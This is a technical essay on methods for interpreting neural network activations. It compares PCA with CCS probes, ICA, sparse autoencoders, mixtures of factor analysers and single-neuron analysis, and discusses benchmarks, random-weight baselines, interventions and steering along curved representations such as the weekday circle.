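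The second experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. PC1 separated the reviews by Alice's opinion rather than by their actual sentiment. The model does not necessarily represent Alice's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, PC1 might only have reflected whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the answer. Like truth, this match changes sign between the two texts of a pair, so subtraction doubles it too. In a model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

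PCA did better in the third experiment. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting points, yet almost half of them predicted Alice's wrong answers for companies. PCA remained accurate. A plot of the first three components showed four clusters, for the combinations of topic and Alice's opinion, so her opinion was present in the activations but did not determine how PCA sorted the texts.

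The wording of the prompt mattered even without a planted distractor. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, PCA did poorly with a plain prompt and better when the prompt included instructions to read the questions literally. The clusters for true and false answers also became clearer in the plot. A few sentences of instructions can evidently change the length of δ, and without labels it is difficult to know which prompt has made truth the largest difference.

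The distractors are artificial, and the PCA method did work with the normal prompts. But the experiments rule out the assumption that it works because it detects truth. PC1 captures whatever differs most between the pairs, which can be the correct answer when the pairs are well chosen.

Later methods tried to control what remains in the differences. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the original normalisation removes only the most prominent feature, the difference between the two answer words, and that the next most prominent one need not be knowledge. It therefore normalises within clusters of activations. If one cluster held the banana prompts and another the shed prompts, subtracting each cluster's mean would remove the distractor, but this depends on the clusters following the distractor and not the answer.

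The research group EleutherAI built another method, VINC-S, on the PCA version of CCS, partly because CCS results varied so much between runs, datasets and models. VINC-S stands for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. Variance is what PCA maximizes. Supervision reintroduces labels, which gives up some of the appeal of working without them but provides a way to tell truth from a distractor with more variance.

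### Simple and complex features

The variance formula does not explain why δ is long for some concepts and short for others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this by training networks to compute several features of the same input. Because they chose the features, they could check that a network had learned all of them before comparing how it represented each one.

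The networks represented some features much more strongly than others, even when they had learned them all. Simple features accounted for more of the variance than complex ones. Features also tended to account for more variance if the network had learned them earlier or if they were more common in the training data, and their position in the output sequence mattered too. One complex feature had four binary inputs, which a network would naturally add up first. A simple feature that the network could read directly from its input would dominate a PCA plot, even though the network computed the simple and complex features equally well.

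Networks usually learn simple features first, which explains part of the gap but not all of it. The gap narrowed when Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, trained a network on the complex feature before the simple one. They point out that the natural ways of representing a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, while a nonlinear feature can have several representations that are not equivalent. A network might use more than one of these at once, which could spread a complex feature's variance across several directions. They also cite work that found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

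These biases put rare concepts at a double disadvantage in a survey. A concept that was rare in training tends to have a shorter δ, and if it is also rare in the researcher's sample, q(1 − q) is small. The researcher can increase q(1 − q) by including more examples of the concept, but δ is a property of the trained network.

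## Comparison with other methods and tests by intervention

Because PCA uses only covariances and keeps its components at right angles, methods without these limits can find structure that it misses.

| Method | What it uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Covariances | At most d perpendicular directions, ordered by variance |
| Independent component analysis | Covariances and the shapes of histograms | At most d directions at any angle, in no natural order |
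| SAE | A penalty on the number of active directions | Usually many more than d directions, at any angle |
| Probe | Labels | A direction for each labelled property |
| Mixture of factor analysers | The density of activations in each region | Many centres, each with a few local directions |

### Independent components and sparse directions

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each activation as a sum of independent contributions. Such sums look more Gaussian than their parts, so ICA searches for the directions with the least Gaussian histograms.

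Suppose two independent concepts, A and B, each contribute 1 or −1 at random along unit vectors a and b, which are 60 degrees apart. The principal components then lie along a + b and a − b, with variances of 1.5 and 0.5. PC1 has 75% of the variance, but its score depends equally on both concepts. Most versions of ICA begin by whitening the data, which makes the two concept directions perpendicular and leaves only a rotation to find. Along either concept direction, the whitened scores form two spikes with a kurtosis of 1. Along the diagonal between the two directions, the scores form three spikes with a kurtosis of 2. ICA rotates the axes until the kurtosis is as far from 3 as possible, then undoes the whitening.

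ICA cannot separate two concepts if their contributions to the activations are both Gaussian, because the whitened activations then have the same distribution in every direction. It is also a form of projection pursuit, so with too few activations it can find directions that look non-Gaussian even in pure noise.

In 2023, Yamagiwa and colleagues applied ICA to embeddings of words and images. They could interpret many of the axes, and found similar ones in different languages. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) compared ICA with PCA on 28 artificial image filters, which they had built to differ in the frequency, angle and phase of the edges they responded to. With either three or six components, ICA found all three properties, while PCA missed the angle. The researchers suggest that PCA may have missed it because its components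 must be at right angles to each other.

The researchers then tried PCA and ICA on the first two layers of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. They looked for seven properties that they expected from an earlier catalogue of its neurons. ICA with 16 components found all seven in both layers. PCA missed two in the first layer and one in the second. Standard ICA software keeps only the leading principal components before it rotates them, so the two methods probably described the same 16-dimensional space. If so, PCA had kept the missing properties but spread them over several axes. The researchers judged the matches by eye and warn that people notice the changes they expect to see.

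SAEs also don't require directions to be at right angles, but their penalty on active directions can split up simple structure. For example, a network might represent blue squares, blue circles, red squares and red circles, with colour along one direction and shape along another. If colour varies more than shape, PCA returns colour as PC1 and shape as PC2. An SAE could use one direction for each colour and one for each shape, but every object would then need two active directions. With a separate direction for each of the four combinations, every object needs only one, so the penalty favours that solution. If later layers use colour and shape separately, PCA's description is closer to how the model computes.

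### Regions with their own components

Both PCA and SAEs use the same directions everywhere in activation space. A mixture of factor analysers divides the space into regions instead, and gives each region its own centre and a small set of local directions. An activation in region k has the form

x = μ(k) + W(k)z + noise,

where μ(k) is the centre, the columns of W(k) are the local directions, and z is a short list of scores. Factor analysis resembles PCA but estimates a separate noise level for each coordinate. As with components that have equal eigenvalues, the columns of W(k) can rotate among themselves, so only the space they span has a meaning.

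Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted such mixtures to the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit used 100 million activations and between 1,000 and 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one containing uses of the token "National", where the local directions separated the token's contexts. Others were broad, such as a region for films whose local directions separated genres. Regions generally became narrower as their number increased, although most of Llama's were still broad with 32,000.

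A language model did the labelling, and the researchers checked its labels against those of graduate students. Both the model and the students could answer that they saw no pattern, but they rarely did. The patterns may be clear, or labellers may find a pattern in almost any dozen texts. A control with randomly chosen texts would help to distinguish these explanations. The description is also large. With 32,000 regions, it has 352,000 vectors, or about 1.4 billion numbers, for one layer of Llama, while a complete set of principal components for the same layer has about 17 million numbers.

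### Structure that the covariance matrix does not contain

PCA can miss a pattern even with unlimited data. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial data with two perpendicular hidden directions, u and v. In the main example, each point has a hidden number λ, drawn from a standard Gaussian, which moves it along u, and a second number ν, which moves it along v. The value of ν is −√2 if λ is between −0.67 and 0.67, and √2 otherwise. The researchers add noise with variance 1 in every direction, then shrink the data along v until the variance there is also 1.

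The two hidden numbers are dependent but uncorrelated, like a normal variable and its square. The covariance matrix is therefore the same as it would be if v contained only noise. PC1 is u, with a variance of 2, and every direction perpendicular to u has a variance of 1. PCA cannot distinguish v from the other perpendicular directions, and there may be thousands of them.

A histogram along v would still show the pattern. After the shrinking, the two groups have means of −0.82 and 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.58 each, so the means are 2.8 standard deviations apart and the groups form two peaks.

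The researchers gave the same data to a very small autoencoder, with a single hidden unit. It reconstructs a point x as

x̂ = w · σ(w · x),

where training chooses the vector w and σ is a fixed function (this leaves out a scaling factor). If σ returns its input unchanged, the best w is simply PC1. If σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, w comes to point partly along u and partly along v. Training first turns w towards u. Points that are extreme along u tend to lie on the positive side of v, and the nonlinear function turns this dependence into a pull towards v.

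The result depends on the choice of function. The S-shaped function tanh treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, so the pull cancels in this example, and training with a squaring function finds neither direction quickly. The researchers proved their results on early training for unlimited data. They relied on methods from statistical physics for finite samples, and simulations with 2,000 coordinates mostly agreed with the predictions.

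The autoencoder that finds v also has a larger reconstruction error than PCA. For any σ, its reconstruction lies on the line through w, and the closest point on that line to x is the orthogonal projection of x. But PCA's direction did no better than guessing at predicting which side of v a new point lay on. Choosing the method that explains more variance would therefore select PCA here, even though it misses the pattern.

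Someone who already has a PCA plot can find v without an autoencoder. Subtracting the average of the points with middling PC1 scores from the average of those with extreme scores gives a vector along v. This takes almost no compute for any component, but it only detects dependence on the size of the score.

### Benchmarks for detecting and steering concepts

On real models, the largest difference between methods seems to come from whether they use labels. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well a method detects a given concept in a text and how well it steers a model towards that concept. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines ratings for the concept, instruction following and fluency. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

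| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between group averages | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE direction chosen by its description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| PC1 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers used labels to choose the SAE direction, detection rose to about 0.92. So the SAE often had a suitable direction, but the written description did not identify it. PCA may also have had a suitable direction that the benchmark missed, because the benchmark used only the first component and the concept could have been on a later one.

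MIB, another benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can locate a variable that the model uses, such as the digit to carry in an addition. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies the part of the activation that supposedly contains the variable from one run to the other, and checks whether the answer changes as it should. PCA has a better chance here because a trained mask can choose which principal components to copy, so the variable need not be on PC1. With the mask, PCA did better than SAEs on some tasks. SAE directions were no better overall than the original coordinates, and the best method learned its directions from labelled pairs of inputs.

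Shafran and colleagues report that mixtures of factor analysers also did well in tests of this kind, beating a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks and often coming close to the best one. Moving activations towards the centre of a region steered the models better than SAE directions did in most settings, typically scoring twice as high.

### Principal components or single neurons

The easiest alternative to PCA is to keep the original axes and study single neurons. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues argue against this for AlexNet, an image classifier. In its first fully connected layer, 42 principal components contained 80% of the variance, whereas it took the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to reach the same share. In most layers, removing the leading components also reduced accuracy faster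 than removing the leading neurons did.

PCA was certain to score highest on variance, because no other set of 42 perpendicular directions can contain more. The variance figures show how strongly the neurons are correlated, but not which set of directions the network uses. The removal test is better evidence, but it also favours the components, because removing a direction with more variance changes the activations more. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance from both.

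The researchers also showed 22 people two rows of images for a component or a neuron, one ordered from low to high scores and the other shuffled, and asked them to pick the row that changed smoothly. On average, people were more accurate for components than for neurons in every layer. This shows that people can follow the change along a component, which is necessary for interpreting it but doesn't guarantee that the component corresponds to one concept.

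Earlier work on the same network favours individual neurons as units of analysis. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) rotated AlexNet's activations at random and counted how many visual concepts matched single axes before and after. The count fell as the rotation grew, so the original axes, which are the neurons, matched more concepts than random axes did. The two results are compatible because principal components are not random axes. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adds a more theoretical objection to PCA. It defines completeness as how well a set of concepts preserves the network's predictions. Principal components maximise completeness only under very strict conditions, since the best reconstruction of one layer may not give the best predictions at the output.

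The debate has recently moved to language models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons have an understandable job, and that researchers misread early evidence that some have several unrelated jobs. He treats a neuron's positive and negative values as separate "poles" and estimates, from preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He stresses that these figures depend on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing.

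The companion study by Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random texts with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because for a baseball neuron the model only has to tell passages about baseball from texts on other subjects. In a harder test, the second model simulated the neuron's strong responses word by word. When the neuron was switched off, the simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair.

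Two related results support the general direction. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of the texts that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active for both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, which seem unrelated, but it added the token "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer.

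A description of a model in terms of its neurons is still long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in prediction loss below 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A plot can show two or three components at a time, and a person could perhaps read a few dozen neuron descriptions, so both methods leave most of the computation unseen.

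Much of the disagreement disappears once the two sides specify which part of the network they mean. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to pack extra concepts into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, partly because doing so everywhere would cause too much interference. Since MLP neurons have their own nonlinear functions, unlike residual-stream coordinates, it makes sense to try single neurons first inside an MLP, and components or learned directions first in the residual stream. However, AlexNet's neurons also have nonlinear functions, and components still did better than single neurons there on the measures of Dey and colleagues.

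A direction can be useful for steering without being the best detector. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons without training on labels and found that these neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons of the same kind detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

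### SAE directions that rebuild components

SAEs and PCA overlap more than their definitions suggest. Most SAE directions are active on few tokens, but some are active on a large proportion. In 2025, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues sorted these dense directions into several kinds, including some that tracked position in a text and others that reconstructed leading principal components. The dense directions often came in pairs that pointed opposite ways. This makes sense because an SAE's entries cannot be negative, so it needs two directions to represent a component with both positive and negative scores.

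Dense SAE directions seem to reflect something in the activations rather than a fault in SAE training. When researchers removed the space that the dense directions span and trained new SAEs on what was left, few dense directions came back. A survey that uses both SAEs and PCA should not count a dense SAE direction and the matching principal component as two independent findings.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

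Another result from 2025 is a warning for all of these methods. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. The SAE directions scored similarly for interpretability to those from trained transformers.

A random network still receives real text, and it turns the same token into similar activations each time. It can therefore have a direction that is active only for the word "Tuesday", which a person or a language model would find easy to describe. This direction would score well because the score measures whether a direction matches a pattern in the text.

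Japanese and English sentences share few tokens, so they might form two clusters on the first principal component even in an untrained model. Running the survey on a copy of the network with random weights shows which patterns need training. Random copies lack some features of a trained model, such as massive activations, so one should apply the same scaling to both and compare several random copies. A pattern that appears only in the trained network must depend on something it learned, but the network might not use that pattern.

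### Patterns in the activations that the model ignores

Some researchers doubt that methods like PCA and SAEs can find the units a model computes with, because these methods look at the activations of one layer at a time. Activations contain many patterns from the data, including some that the network doesn't use. Suppose every input to a network is a pair of numbers on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. The curve will appear in the activations, and a plot may show it clearly, even though no later step depends on it.

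A network with two hidden units is enough to show how badly PCA can go wrong. Let the input x be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The network adds them to produce its output, |x|. An input of 0.5 gives the activation (0.5, 0), and an input of −0.5 gives (0, 0.5). The covariance matrix is

C = (1/48) · [[5, −3], [−3, 5]].

PC1 is (1, −1)/√2 and accounts for 80% of the variance. Its scores are proportional to x. PC2 is (1, 1)/√2 and accounts for the other 20%. The output depends only on the sum of the two units, so it depends entirely on PC2. Someone surveying the layer would conclude that it mostly represents the sign and size of x. That is true of the activations, but the network discards the sign in the next step.

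The problem grows with more units. A network could approximate x² by adding up ten ReLUs with suitable weights. Its activations have ten dimensions, but only the direction of the output weights affects the result. The other nine are by-products of the calculation, and we can't tell from the activations alone which direction matters.

Running PCA on gradients instead of activations can help because gradients carry information about the later layers. The gradient g of the output with respect to the activation shows how a small change in each coordinate would change the output. The method takes the leading eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ. In the two-unit network, the gradient is (1, 1) for every input, so the method finds the right direction. The gradients must not be centred here, because they are all equal and centring would make them zero. In a larger model, the researcher also has to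 choose which output to differentiate. Gradients describe only small changes, and they can be large along a direction in which real activations hardly vary, so it helps to consider gradients and activations together.

One good reply to the general objection is that for many purposes, such as monitoring, it is useful to know which concepts are present even if the model divides them up differently. A direction that responds to red squares is still informative when the model represents "red" and "square" separately. Critics answer that the original coordinates also contain everything the model represents, so finding directions that contain it is not much of an achievement. The hard part is choosing the right directions, which requires looking at what the model does with them.

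### Changing a score while the model runs

An intervention tests this directly. If v is a component of length 1 and s is an activation's score on it, then

x′ = x + (t − s)v

changes the score to t and leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was. Setting t to the average score removes the information on that component. Taking t from another input tests whether the model then behaves as it would for that input. In the two-unit network, either change along PC1 leaves the output exactly the same, which exposes the component as irrelevant despite its 80% of the variance.

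Interventions can also create activations that no input would produce. Setting the PC1 score to its average turns (0.5, 0) into (0.25, 0.25), which makes both units active. This is harmless when the network only adds the units, but the unusual combination could affect a later nonlinear step. A change in the output might then come from the unusual activation rather than from the concept.

Tests that remove the variation along a principal component need to control for the size of the change. If PC1 has 30% of the variance in 4,096 dimensions, its scores have a standard deviation about 35 times that of a typical random direction. Removing the variation along PC1 therefore disturbs the activations far more than removing it along a random direction, so a larger effect is not surprising. A better comparison is to add random displacements of the same length as those caused by removing the variation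 along PC1.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the direction the researcher pushes along. In the example with concepts A and B at 60 degrees, a direction perpendicular to b gives the cleanest reading of A, because B has no influence on the score. But moving an activation by 1 along that direction raises A by 1.15 and lowers B by 0.58. Moving along PC1 raises both concepts by 0.58. To change A alone, the researcher has to move along a itself. An accurate probe or a component with a large effect may therefore not give the right direction for changing just one concept.

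### The circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find circles for weekdays and months, which they plotted on principal components. These circles are a good test case because a model could use them for calendar arithmetic. The researchers asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also had a circle of weekdays but answered only 8 weekday questions correctly, barely more than the 7 expected from guessing, so having the circle is not enough to calculate with it.

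The researchers recorded the residual stream at the token for the starting day and reduced it to five principal components. They then fitted a linear map from these components to a circle with the seven days evenly spaced in order. The fit alone is weak evidence for a circle. The map has six adjustable numbers for each coordinate of the circle (one per component, plus a constant), and there are only seven days, so it could bring almost any seven average activations close to the required positions. A good fit for the twelve months is considerably stronger evidence.

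The interventions are more convincing. The researchers changed the position on the circle from one day to another while the model answered a question, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. The model's answer shifted towards the answer for the new day, nearly as much as when they copied the entire activation from a question about that day. Two dimensions should not have produced most of the effect if the order of the days on the circle were an accident of the fit.

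They also tried positions between the days and at different distances from the centre. The model's preferred answer largely followed the angle. One would expect this if the model uses the circle as a circle, but would have no reason to expect it if the days were seven unrelated points. The result covers two models and one narrow kind of question, and the models may represent weekdays differently when a text only mentions them.

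### Steering along curves

When a model's activations for the weekdays lie on a circle, moving in a straight line is a poor way to change one day into another. Monday and Thursday are three-sevenths of a turn apart, or about 154 degrees, so the midpoint of the line between them is only 22% as far from the centre as a real weekday. Distance from the centre partly reflects how strongly the model represents a weekday at all, so the midpoint resembles a faint mixture of days. A path along the circle stays as far from the centre as a real weekday and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

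Steering experiments by Sarfati and colleagues show the same difference in a model's output. Steering along a curved path changed the predicted mean without increasing the spread.

Regions offer a simpler way to stay near real activations. Shafran and colleagues steered by moving an activation part of the way to a centre μ,

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ,

with α between 0 and 1. The usual method adds the same vector to every activation, which can push those that already have the property far beyond the normal range. If the centre has a score of 5, adding 4 takes an activation from 1 to 5 but another from 9 to 13. Moving halfway to the centre takes them to 3 and 7.

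Each step still moves in a straight line, so a long step can leave the curve. To follow a circle, one could move through the centres of neighbouring regions in turn. A large α also overwrites most of the activation, including other information the model uses. At α = 1, every activation becomes the same point, the centre. A successful change of topic would then show that the centre contains the topic, but it would be little evidence that the model still used the rest of the text. The results should therefore include a measure of what else the intervention changed.
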